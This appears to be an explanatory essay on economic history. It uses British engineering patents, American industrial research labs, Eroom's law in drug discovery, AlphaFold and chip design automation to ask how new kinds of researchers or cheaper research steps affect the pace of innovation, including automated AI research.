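Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, traced the new profession of engineering through 11,243 British patents from 1700 to 1849. Most of the patents give the inventor's occupation, and Hanlon matched the names by hand to about 8,300 individuals. Engineers took out almost no patents before 1760, but about 10 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 per cent by the 1840s and nearly 30 per cent by the 1860s. Biographies of notable Britons in science and technology show a similar rise, with engineers making up about a fifth of those born in the first half of the nineteenth century.

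Hanlon compared the verbs in 439 engineers' biographies with those in the biographies of manufacturers and scientists to find out what engineers did differently. The verb most typical of engineers was "design", while "sell" was more typical of manufacturers and "publish" of scientists.

Engineers also patented more. They averaged 2.07 patents each, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for the different groups of manufacturers. Each engineer's patents covered about 2.5 categories of technology, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 for manufacturers, but only because engineers had more patents. Individually, their patents were no broader than anyone else's. Engineers' patents also seem to have been better. From 1852, keeping a patent in force beyond three years cost £50, when a full-time worker earned about £33 a year, and owners renewed only 18 per cent of patents. The renewal rate for engineers' patents was 4.6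 percentage points higher than for patents by people who were neither engineers nor manufacturers, while the rate for manufacturers' patents was only 1.4 points higher.

Talented inventors might have chosen to become engineers. The patent records first list Joseph Bramah as a cabinet maker, in 1778, and as an "engineer" only in 1795, with his hydraulic press. Hanlon therefore compared people like Bramah before and after they started to call themselves engineers. They took out about 0.25 more patents a year afterward, a large rise given an average of 0.32. But inventors enter the data as engineers only when they file a patent, which inflates the figure for that first year. Excluding that year reduces the gain to 0.07, and Hanlon thinks the true figure lies somewhere in between. The comparison still can't rule out that people took the title because their inventions had begun to succeed.

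A more basic problem is that Hanlon counted patents per person, not per hour of work. A full-time inventor should produce more than a mill owner who invents in the evenings, even if he is no better at it. In the idea production function, longer hours increase research effort, L, and only greater output per hour is an improvement in method, but patents per person can't be used to distinguish the two.

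Engineers patented more often than makers of machinery, but the difference was too small to account for much of the growth in patenting. If the engineers of the 1840s had patented only as often as makers of machinery did, Britain would have had about 6 per cent fewer patents in that decade. Most of the growth came from an increase in the number of people taking out patents, which was more than six times as high in 1830–1849 as in 1770–1789, rather than from more patents per inventor. The 6 per cent figure could understate the new profession's importance, because the profession may have drawn some of those people into invention and its patents may have been worth more than the average.

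The change is easier to see in civil engineering. Hanlon examined 338 major British projects and found that people who had never run a major project before led about 75 per cent of those from 1600 to 1760, and about 35 per cent of those after 1760. When Parliament commissioned Westminster Bridge, the most expensive British infrastructure project of the first half of the eighteenth century, it chose Charles Labelye, who had never worked on a major project even as an assistant. Smeaton later oversaw eighteen major projects and trained five engineers who went on to run others.

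France provides a partial comparison. French engineers also took out more patents than other French inventors between 1791 and 1843, but their share of patents did not rise sharply, and manufacturers continued to dominate patenting. This fits the idea that the engineering profession helped Britain pull ahead. But it is only one comparison, and *Why Britain?* (Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger, 2022) gives another reason for Britain's lead: its inventors worked in technologies that were more central to the network through which inventions influence one another.

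### Could a profession sustain growth?

Hanlon's theory begins with Adam Smith's observation that specialists produce more. At first, everyone in his model works in production and occasionally discovers an improvement by chance. Full-time research has a fixed cost and isn't profitable until there is enough existing knowledge to build on. Until then, technology improves slowly. If inventors can then learn the necessary skills cheaply, and property rights let them profit from their inventions, a research profession appears. Its share of the population grows and then levels off, while the economy moves to a permanently faster rate of growth.

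The claim that the acceleration is permanent depends on an assumption Hanlon took from Romer's 1990 growth model, that each researcher becomes more productive in proportion to the stock of knowledge. This is equivalent to setting the difficulty parameter β to zero. With β above zero, the new profession would bring only a one-off gain. In a short essay based on the paper, Hanlon offers the rise of the engineer as a historical reference point for thinking about AI. It is useful for understanding how a new kind of inventor can take over a growing share of invention, but the lasting acceleration comes from the model, not the patent data.

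### From the workshop to the laboratory

The modern research laboratory began in German chemistry. In the 1820s Justus von Liebig set up a laboratory in Giessen that combined research with teaching, and visitors came from abroad to study how it worked. By the 1870s and 1880s, dye companies such as BASF and Hoechst had their own research laboratories. By 1891 Bayer had a central laboratory with a scientific library and a seminar room, as well as smaller laboratories for particular applications.

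Thomas Edison's "Invention Factory" at Menlo Park in New Jersey produced many patents, but it was an extension of his own workshop and he controlled it personally. The research laboratory that General Electric opened in 1900 had no direct connection with it. Many American firms bought inventions from outsiders and saw little reason to employ inventors. In 1885 the head of the patent department at American Bell, whose successor AT&T later ran the famous Bell Labs, wrote that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors".

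*Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) describes several changes that made laboratories more attractive. Mergers had created very large firms, which could apply an improvement to a huge volume of production. The share of Americans who finished secondary school rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to 30 per cent in 1930. During the First World War, the British blockade cut off German dyes and chemicals and exposed how much American industry depended on German laboratories. In response, firms built their own laboratories after the war.

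### The break in the 1920s

Hartog and colleagues studied how the laboratories affected invention by digitising about half a million pages of patent yearbooks, covering 1.6 million American patents. They linked the inventors to census records, which gave their occupations, ages and birthplaces, and linked the firms that owned the patents to national surveys of industrial laboratories. They could match only about 46 per cent of inventors to the census and 2,504 of 7,990 laboratories to a patent owner, so the study probably undercounts laboratory patents.

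Many trends changed direction abruptly in the early 1920s. The share of patents granted to teams had been flat or falling slightly for decades, then rose for the rest of the century. Nearly all of the increase up to 1945 came from firms, especially those with laboratories. Engineers, who made up 0.7 per cent of the labour force, accounted for 25 per cent of patents by the 1940s. In an earlier draft, Hartog and colleagues calculated that 1,172 firms with laboratories produced a quarter of all American patents between 1940 and 1945.

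The teams also changed. Nineteenth-century inventors often worked with relatives, whom Hartog and colleagues identified by their shared surnames, and a typical pair might be a machinist and a factory hand. After 1920, the common pairs were two kinds of engineer, or a chemist and a chemical engineer. Laboratory teams were more likely than independent ones to work together again, and distance limited their collaborations less. It seems that inventors could now trust each other because they shared an employer, as they once had because they were family.

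Laboratories drew on a narrower part of the population than independent invention did, which would have offset some of the gain from employing inventors in them. Women never accounted for more than 2 per cent of inventors between 1856 and 1945, and in the 1940s their share in firms was about a fifth of their share among independent inventors, and in laboratories about a seventh. The share of foreign-born inventors fell in all three groups after 1920, but much faster in firms and laboratories.

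### Did laboratories produce newer ideas?

This evidence shows that the organisation of invention changed, but not that ideas came faster. To study the pace of ideas, Hartog and colleagues measured the novelty of patents. The patent office sorts inventions into 474 broad classes, such as wood turning or information security, and the researchers counted a patent as novel if no earlier patent had listed the same combination of classes. The share of novel patents fell in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and rose rapidly from 1920 to 1950, in all six broad areas of technology.

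The measure is crude but has some validity. Patents that other researchers identified as breakthroughs from their wording were 84 per cent more likely than others to contain a new combination. However, the measure compares only exact combinations. If an earlier patent listed wood turning, tool driving and barrel making, a later one that lists only wood turning and tool driving still counts as novel. A patent that lists many classes is also more likely to be the first with its exact list, and patents listed more classes over time. That steady trend could explain some of the rise, but not the sudden turn around 1920 or a later fall.

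Between 1856 and 1945, an average of 5.4 per cent of patents were novel. The share was 3.3 percentage points higher for laboratory teams than for independent inventors who worked alone and were not engineers, a difference equal to about 60 per cent of the average. Independent teams had no advantage over these lone inventors, so the laboratory teams' advantage apparently came from the setting in which they worked. Part of it reflects the fields that laboratories chose, since the estimates for teams shrink by about a third when patents are compared within the same field and year.

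These figures suggest a moderate effect on the country as a whole. If firms with laboratories produced a quarter of patents, and the full 3.3-point advantage applied to every one, the national share of novel patents would have risen by about 0.8 points, from 5.4 to 6.2 per cent. The true increase could be larger because laboratories were undercounted. Team patents were 60 per cent more likely to be novel, but each took at least two inventors, so teams did not necessarily produce more novelty per inventor. The strongest argument for laboratories is that some combinations need expertise that no single person has, so two people working separately would not have found them.

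Firms' advantage didn't last. Radically new combinations became less common from the 1950s, and in the last quarter of the century firms' teams produced fewer of them than independent teams did. Hartog and colleagues suggest that teams may have become too large for firms to coordinate, because the number of pairs of people who might need to coordinate rises with the square of the team's size. If they are right, laboratories partly served to keep the duplication parameter λ from falling as more people worked on a problem, but this worked only up to a certain scale. Automated research would face the same difficulty at a far larger scale, unless AI systems are much better than people at sharing what they know. The Harvard Growth Lab's *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-powered collaboration tools could make coordination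 easier today, as laboratories did a century ago.

### The productivity record

If laboratories raised the pace of progress, American total factor productivity should have grown faster after they spread. Estimates differ on whether it did. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reviews the economist Robert Gordon's figures, which put growth at 0.46 per cent a year from 1890 to 1920, only about a quarter of the rate over the next fifty years. Growth then slowed again. This rise and fall closely match those of the industrial laboratory. But Moses Abramovitz and Paul David estimated that productivity in the economy outside farming grew 1.38 per cent a year from 1905 to 1927 and 1.54 per cent from 1929 to 1948. By their estimates, the arrival of laboratories made little difference.

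American industrial research kept expanding through the Great Depression. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) reports that American companies founded an average of 66 laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928 and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. Research employment in manufacturing rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. Field uses the economist John Kendrick's data to argue that productivity grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of American history.

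| Period | Productivity growth per year, Field | Productivity growth per year, Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 1.97% | – |
| 1929–1941 | 2.27% | 1.86% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.51% | – |
| 1948–1960 | – | 1.98% |
| 1960–1973 | – | 2.21% |

Bakker and colleagues disagree with Field about the 1930s largely because of schooling. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 attending high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. Kendrick's method missed most of the resulting improvement in workers' skills and so counted it as technical progress. After correcting for this, Bakker and colleagues found that growth was a little faster after the war than in the 1930s. Field maintains his view in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), which puts growth outside farming at almost 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

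On either set of figures, productivity growth rose far less than research did. Research employment in manufacturing more than quadrupled between 1927 and 1940, while productivity growth in Field's table rose only from 1.97 to 2.27 per cent. Some of the new researchers probably replaced independent inventors, and some of their results reached the market only later. Field argues that firms in the 1950s and 1960s drew on a "larder" of techniques built up in the 1930s. Such a delay could also explain why productivity grew fastest after 1960, when radical combinations were already becoming rarer. But if the delay can be anything from five to thirty years, almost any pattern of growth would be consistent with laboratories having sped up progress.

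### Rival explanations

Electrification is the most obvious rival explanation. Mostly in the 1920s, factories replaced overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, which let them move to single-storey buildings and rearrange their machines. The gains came long after the first power stations. Bakker and colleagues estimate that four groups of "great inventions", including electricity and the internal combustion engine, directly produced just under 40 per cent of productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. The rest came from a wide range of industries, including construction, farming and food. Laboratories deserve some of the credit for electrification, because they improved electrical equipment. Still, progress this widespread is hard to credit mainly to a few research-intensive industries.

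Laboratories don't explain all of America's productivity growth in the 1930s. The railways held more than a quarter of the country's private business capital in 1941, and their productivity growth rose from 1.63 per cent a year in the 1920s to 2.91 per cent between 1929 and 1941. Field attributes this rise largely to better organisation, at a time when the railways were investing little. Governments also built roads, bridges and airports, which helped lorry firms and shops that had no laboratories.

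War research cannot explain the growth of the 1930s, because by the end of 1941 the United States had done only 2.5 per cent of its 1941–45 military spending. Field also doubts that the war caused the post-war boom, because productivity growth slowed between 1941 and 1948 and much of what factories learned was about aircraft and ships that they soon stopped making. His argument is stronger against learning on the production line than against wartime research, because radar, microwave technology and advances in materials could have taken years to affect civilian productivity.

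Schooling is harder to separate from laboratories. Bakker and colleagues' figures exclude its direct effect on workforce skills, but schools and colleges also trained the engineers whom laboratories hired. Hartog and colleagues say their study shows correlations and can only hint at causes. Laboratories, schooling and large firms grew at the same time and probably reinforced each other, so no estimate of laboratories' separate contribution is reliable.

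### How laboratories could matter while growth stayed steady

Income per person grew steadily at about 2 per cent a year, with no lasting jump when laboratories spread. Laboratories could still have raised the pace of invention, because income also depends on schooling, investment and hours of work, and so can grow steadily while the contribution of technology rises and falls. More importantly, research may have been getting harder, in which case laboratories were needed to keep growth from slowing.

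Suppose β is 3, λ is 1 and technology is growing by 2 per cent a year. The difficulty of research then rises by about 6 per cent a year. With the same number of researchers and the same methods, growth would fall to 1 per cent after about 17 years and to 0.5 per cent after 50. Holding it at 2 per cent for 50 years would take a roughly twentyfold increase in effective research effort. If laboratories doubled what each researcher could achieve over that time, they would supply about 1.4 of the 6 percentage points needed each year, and growth in the number of researchers would have to supply the rest. Laboratories may also have helped with that, by making it practical to employ researchers in the thousands. Technology would then be much more advanced by the end of the period than it would have been without laboratories, even though its growth had not visibly accelerated.

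Hartog and colleagues found two signs that invention was getting harder. The share of novel patents was falling before laboratories spread, and inventors began to need more time to learn their trade. Young inventors born before 1880 tended to use more technologies, and newer ones, than their older contemporaries. Those born after 1880 started out behind their elders and overtook them only in their thirties. We would expect both findings if knowledge had outgrown what one craftsman could master. They do not show how much of the difficulty laboratories overcame. Growth would have been just as steady if companies had merely taken over work that independent inventors would otherwise have done.

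## What happened in drug discovery when single research steps became far cheaper?

The effect of industrial laboratories is hard to isolate partly because nobody recorded what each step of their research cost before and after. Drug research is better documented. Between 1950 and 2010, several of its steps became hundreds or thousands of times cheaper or faster, and American regulators counted the new drugs they approved. Yet by 2010 the industry was spending about a hundred times as much on research per new drug as in 1950.

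### From target to approved drug

A modern drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists assemble a library of compounds and screen it by testing which ones bind to the target or change what it does. They modify the best ones to make them more potent and less toxic, then try them in cells and animals. The compounds that still look promising go into trials in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, Phase 2 trials look for an effect in patients, and Phase 3 trials measure that effect in much larger groups. Finally, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether doctors in the United States may prescribe the drug.

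Each step filters out candidates, and the cost per surviving candidate rises along the way. Most of the famous improvements came in the early, cheap steps. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote these estimates from a 2012 review:

| Step | Improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making compounds | About 800 times as many drug-like molecules per chemist per year | 1980s and 1990s |
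| Screening compounds against protein targets | Cost down tenfold | From the mid-1990s |
| Reading DNA | More than a billion times faster | From the 1970s |
| Working out protein structures with X-rays | At least a thousand times fewer hours of work | From the 1960s |

The gain in making compounds came from combinatorial chemistry. Chemists react sets of building blocks in every combination instead of making molecules one at a time. A hundred blocks of one kind and a hundred of another can give 10,000 products. In high-throughput screening, robots test these libraries of compounds. Faster DNA sequencing helped researchers find new targets, and protein structures helped them design compounds to fit those targets.

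### New drugs per billion dollars

In 2012, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is about a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the exponential improvement of computer chips), with "Moore" spelled backwards.

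Better tools and roughly a hundred times as much money together only kept the number of new drugs per year steady. According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the FDA approved 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. The wider economy followed the same pattern, but in drug discovery we also know that individual steps improved enormously.

The decline in the number of new drugs per billion dollars of spending stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have since roughly doubled, but spending has grown too. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview by Pablo Lubroth, Scannell said that the number of drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat". Many of the additional drugs are for rare diseases, so they have fewer eligible patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than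 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, also found that efficiency had stabilised but found no sustained improvement. It puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and attributes this to continuing failures late in development.

More recent figures are mixed. Deloitte, the consultancy, forecast that the 20 largest companies would earn a return of 7.0 per cent on their research in 2025, up from 5.9 per cent in 2024. The rise came from a few GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes. Deloitte found that the return without them fell from 3.8 to 2.9 per cent. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that the number of drugs entering companies' pipelines fell by 32 per cent over five years while research spending rose by 45 per cent. Companies therefore added less than half as many new candidates per dollar, although they may have become choosier about what they develop.

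Counting approvals is a crude way to measure progress, because a Covid vaccine that protected billions of people counts the same as a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life. An approval today also requires far more evidence than one in the 1960s. Health gained per dollar therefore may not have fallen a hundredfold, even though drugs approved per dollar did. But the measure would have to be implausibly far off to hide gains as large as those in the table.

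### Why output did not follow

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012. Scannell told Lubroth that he still thinks these causes are broadly right for the period up to 2010.

New drugs have to compete with old ones, which is known as the "better than the Beatles" problem. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works just as well. These generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. A new antidepressant has to be better than good drugs that cost very little, so companies move to diseases where earlier research has failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Ideas for antidepressants are therefore worth less, even though they may be no harder to find than before.

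**Regulation.** Congress tightened the rules for drug approval in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Later scandals led to more requirements, which regulators rarely removed. Scannell now thinks "cautious regulator" was an unfair name for the problem, because regulators reflect what society expects. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors treated many patients as experimental material.

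For decades, drug research was so profitable that companies responded to problems by adding staff and money. Spending rose without a matching rise in drug approvals.

Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve the odds that a compound works in people, and abandoned slower methods that had given them more information. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, using tests on beating guinea-pig heart tissue. In the early 1970s his group improved a class of drugs for excess stomach acid partly by testing compounds in live animals. Each round of testing was slow and covered few compounds, but it measured potency, side effects and how the body handled the drug all at once. Later projects often began by finding the compounds that bound most tightly to a single protein, and these could have faults that chemists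 couldn't fix later. According to Drug Target Review, researchers found every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from the investor's newsletter The Century of Biology, puts most of the blame on the cost of clinical trials. It cites a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. It also cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which attributed about 68 per cent of out-of-pocket development costs to clinical trials and only 7 per cent to all the work before them. On those figures, a company would cut its out-of-pocket costs by only 7 per cent if early research became free. General models of bottlenecks, such as the one in Jones's *Artificial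 Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), formalise this arithmetic.

Cheaper early research could still have saved a lot of money by producing better candidates for trials. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter human trials fail, and most research spending goes on those failures. Scannell and Bosley set out to explain why companies did not find much better candidates when they tested a thousand times as many compounds.

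### Why a slightly worse test can cancel a huge gain in volume

Their model gives every candidate compound two scores. Y is its result in a laboratory test, and R is how well it would do in the final test, which in drug research is approval after trials in patients. Both scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Scannell and Bosley call the correlation between the two scores, ρ, the laboratory test's predictive validity. When ρ is 1, the laboratory test ranks compounds exactly as the final test would, and when ρ is 0, its ranking is no better than chance.

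A compound is good if R exceeds a threshold r, and the company develops it if Y exceeds a threshold y. The company mainly wants to know what share of the compounds it develops are good:

success rate = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

Mass screening lets a company be choosier by setting a higher y. A company that tests 100 compounds for each one it develops can take the top 1%, which puts y at 2.32 standard deviations above the average. If it tests 1,000, it can raise y to 3.09. How much this helps depends on whether the compounds that rank highest in the laboratory are also the best in patients.

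In one of the paper's cases, a tenth of all compounds are good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, a company has to screen 14 compounds for every good one it finds. Out of 100 compounds, the test passes ten, and about seven of those are good. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 require 33 compounds for each good one, and three tests with correlations of 0.6 require 70. The single test also gives a higher success rate among the compounds that pass than either series does.

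The same formula shows how volume trades off against accuracy. Suppose that one compound in 100 is good, and that the correlation between test and patients slips from 0.4 to 0.3:

| Correlation with results in patients | Compounds tested for each one developed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 19% |

Here even a hundredfold increase in volume does not make up for a 0.1 drop in correlation. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider such a drop small or never notice it.

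Testing more compounds sometimes helps more than improving the test. With a correlation of 0.5 and only 100 compounds tested for each one developed, the success rate is about 13 per cent. Testing ten times as many raises it to 23 per cent, while improving the correlation to 0.6 raises it to only 19 per cent. Scannell and Bosley claim only that an extra 0.1 of correlation beats a tenfold gain in volume over much of the range they studied. More volume helps least when the test is poor, and it can help a great deal when the test is good and good compounds are very rare.

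The model shows that a small loss of validity could explain Eroom's law, but not that the loss occurred. Measuring validity properly would mean giving patients many compounds, including many that looked bad in the laboratory, which nobody can do. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that validity fell because the good tests went out of use. Those tests, such as infecting an animal with bacteria and treating it, led quickly to good drugs. Once the drugs became cheap generics, companies lost interest in the disease and the tests were no longer used. Researchers kept using the bad tests because the diseases they were meant for remained uncured, so the average test in use got worse even though no individual test did.

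This hypothesis also fits the recovery after 2010. Sequencing made it possible to identify patients whose disease has a single, simple genetic cause, and researchers can build much better laboratory tests for such diseases. According to The Century of Biology, drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed. If so, cheap sequencing eventually helped by improving the choice of drugs rather than by supplying more targets to screen. Scannell and Bosley already knew about the rise in approvals when they wrote, so the rise supports the hypothesis less than a successful prediction would have.

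### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, recently made one research step almost free. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape by experiment takes months or years and costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000. In July 2021, DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once, and by 2022 the database held more than 200 million. Because the release was sudden, researchers can date its arrival clearly, which they can't do for most meta-inventions.

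Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that laboratories kept solving protein structures by experiment, adding them to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at almost the same rate as before. Researchers used the predictions as an aid in this work. Turning X-ray measurements into a structure usually requires a first guess, which often comes from a similar protein. For proteins with no similar solved structure, the probability that researchers used a first guess rose by 21 percentage points, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study.

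Hill and Stein then measured the effects on other research. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 570,000 proteins they studied had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. They used these proteins as a comparison group because research on them had the least to gain. Basic research on the remaining proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to this group. But experiments testing whether small molecules bind to the newly predicted proteins, an early step in drug development, did not increase significantly. Hill and Stein note that an increase may still come, since biologists first have to establish which of these proteins matter in disease.

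Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, calculated the share of the structure that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence for each of 530,495 proteins. They then compared how research on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins changed after AlphaFold's release. For a protein whose whole structure is predicted with high confidence, new structures in the archive rose by 41 per cent. Further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64 per cent, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. Researchers produced more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer with entirely new folds.

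The 41 per cent rise and Hill and Stein's finding that the overall rate hardly changed can both be true, because Mohnen and Gans measured a difference between proteins. If laboratories moved their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, the difference would grow while the total stayed the same. Hill and Stein found little sign of a move towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, which is at least consistent with this explanation.

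The most favourable results come from a study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned. It covered five million publications and compared AlphaFold with other advances of the same period. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as typical work in structural biology to be cited in clinical articles. Depending on the measure, AlphaFold-related research and researchers were 22.6 to 34.2 per cent more likely to be cited in a patent, but other advances in the field showed a similar increase. Google DeepMind (2025) also cites the lab's finding that users of AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more novel structures, which were more likely to be unlike known ones. The lab describes its results as associations, and scientists who adopt a new tool early are probably more productive and ambitious than their colleagues anyway. The two studies that compare proteins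 are therefore better evidence of what AlphaFold caused.

The studies suggest that AlphaFold's nearly free predictions changed what biologists worked on and made some experiments easier, but have not yet sped up the later steps towards a drug. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) treat AlphaFold as a tool for the design stage of research, and a bottleneck at any other stage can still limit output. Five years is also a short time in drug development, so the lack of an effect on medicine so far is weak evidence about the eventual effect.

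### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI companies have gone beyond protein structures and now design drugs. The Century of Biology reports that companies such as Recursion Pharmaceuticals and Insilico Medicine are developing their own AI-discovered medicines. Enveda uses AI to search for drugs among the chemicals that living things make. Within seven years it had brought a large group of compounds to human trials, and several had strong early results. The companies say AI lets them make drugs faster and with greater clinical success.

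The newsletter's author invests in such companies, and early results are weak evidence of whether a drug will pass the later, larger trials where the industry's most expensive failures occur. People in the industry disagree about whether regulators have approved an AI drug yet, because chemists have used computers to design drugs for decades and no clear line separates AI-designed drugs from ordinary ones. A better test would be whether AI-designed compounds, in a large sample, pass Phase 2 and Phase 3 more often than comparable drugs for the same diseases.

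Scannell thinks the result depends on which laboratory tests the AI learns from. He told Lubroth that many of the first AI drug companies picked tests that were easy to automate instead of tests that resembled human disease. Training AI on data from poor tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic tests and then use AI to run more of them. But he expects the gains to take time, because companies will have to reorganise how they develop drugs.

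### What carries over to AI research

AI research has a similar structure. A full-scale training run is slow and expensive, so researchers try most ideas on small models and choose a few for the large run, much as drug companies test compounds in the laboratory and choose a few for trials in patients. Millions of automated researchers would greatly increase the number of ideas a company could try for each large run, but some ideas that help small models stop helping as the models grow, and others work only in large models.

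In Scannell and Bosley's formula, the benefit of testing more ideas depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Suppose that one idea in 10,000 is worth using in a full-scale run, and that a company goes from testing 1,000 ideas for each one it picks to testing 10,000. If small experiments predict large ones perfectly, the success rate of its picks rises from 10 to 100 per cent. If the correlation is 0.3, the rate rises from about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, which is less than double before rounding.

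AI companies can find out how good their tests are more easily than drug companies can. Training runs take months, rather than the many years needed to develop a drug, and running a bad idea at full scale doesn't endanger patients. Each large run shows how well smaller runs predicted its results, and researchers can test an idea at several sizes to see whether the benefit holds up. AI companies also don't need a regulator's approval to learn whether an idea works.

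AI research may still share the drug industry's problem of good tests going out of use. Once AI systems get nearly every question on a benchmark right, researchers can no longer use it to tell better systems from worse ones, and they have to measure skills that are harder to score. Adding more benchmarks won't necessarily help. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second test can worsen the choice of drug candidates if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with the final outcome.

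Predictive validity also differs between kinds of AI research. If an automated researcher rewrites a program to do the same calculation in half the time, a short test can confirm the gain almost perfectly. Trying many more ideas should produce gains quickly here. A change to how a model learns is more like a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because a small test may be a poor predictor of its value at full scale.

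## Why did computers that help design computers not cause runaway progress?

Engineers design each generation of computer chips on computers that contain the previous one, whereas a new drug or corn hybrid does nothing to speed up the search for the next. That makes chip design the closest precedent for AI systems that build better AI systems. This feedback loop has run for about half a century. Over that period, computing power grew very fast but at a roughly constant rate, and then its growth slowed.

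### From drawing boards to design software

The first integrated circuits held fewer than 100 transistors, which are tiny switches. Until the mid-1970s, engineers designed chips by hand. They drew a diagram of logic gates (small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation), decided where on the chip each gate would go, and drew the wires between them. As chips grew larger, this became too slow and error-prone, so engineers automated one step after another with software called electronic design automation.

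Simulators predict how a circuit will behave before a factory makes it. Place-and-route programs position every gate and then run the wires, within the limits of the manufacturing process. Logic synthesis changed the job more. The engineer writes code that describes how data should move between the chip's storage elements at each clock tick, and software works out a network of gates that does this. A modern chip can have billions of components, and nobody could design one without these programs.

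### How much more could each engineer design?

*Design* (ITRS, 2003), a chapter of the chip industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, estimates how many gates an average designer could complete in a year. The figures come from the research firm Gartner Dataquest and start in 1990, when synthesizing circuits from written descriptions was new.

| Year | What changed | Gates per designer per year |
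|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Automatic placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer handles a whole block, from description to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small finished blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large finished blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Design programs that work as one set | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Automated management of testing | 125,000 |

Output per designer rose 31-fold in 13 years, or about 30 per cent a year. Automation in the strict sense (the rows for 1993, 2001 and 2003) accounts for a factor of only about 3. Reusing existing circuit designs, which owes little to faster computers, accounts for the largest factor, about 6. Giving one engineer the whole block accounts for the remaining 1.6. However, the table leaves out automation gains from before 1990, and the level of productivity is uncertain. A Japanese working group put productivity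 in 1999 at six to twelve times the table's figure.

ITRS also calculated that a chip for a handheld organiser, with 4.9 million gates, cost about $20 million to design in 2003 and would have cost about $630 million with the methods of 1990. In practice, companies limited to the older methods would have settled for a simpler chip. In *Design* (ITRS, 2001), an earlier edition, the equivalent chip had 3 million gates and cost about $15 million to design. The design cost rose by a third in two years despite better tools, mainly because the number of gates grew faster than designers' productivity.

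In 1997 SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by about 40 per cent a year and design productivity by only about 20 per cent. At those rates, filling a chip would take almost five times as many designers after ten years. But according to *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013), the industry never felt the effects of this gap. The number of design engineers on a typical project barely rose between 2007 and 2010, although chips kept growing. Siemens' *Part 4*, which describes the 2010 survey behind that finding, attributes the small rise partly to reuse and automation.

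Foster (2017) reports a much larger gain, five orders of magnitude since 1985, but he measures transistors manufactured per engineer. Making more copies of a chip raises that ratio even if no one designs faster, so it is weak evidence of how much design tools helped.

### Why the loop did not run away

Design software helped engineers use transistors, but it did much less to make transistors smaller. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months to two years, depended mainly on manufacturing. ITRS noted in 2001 that the number of available transistors was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them. A factory with the right process could make a new chip in weeks, but developing a finer process and building a plant for it took years, however good the design software was.

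People also kept doing the work that software could not, most importantly verification, which means checking that a design does what its designers intended. Doubling the number of storage elements on a chip roughly squares the number of states it can be in. Ten one-bit elements have 1,024 possible states, while twenty have more than a million. A simulator tests states one at a time, so it covers a smaller fraction of them as chips grow. By 2003, verification engineers outnumbered designers by two or three to one on the most complex chips. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) attributed this partly to automation, which had produced enormous progress in synthesis and layout, "leaving verification as the bottleneck".

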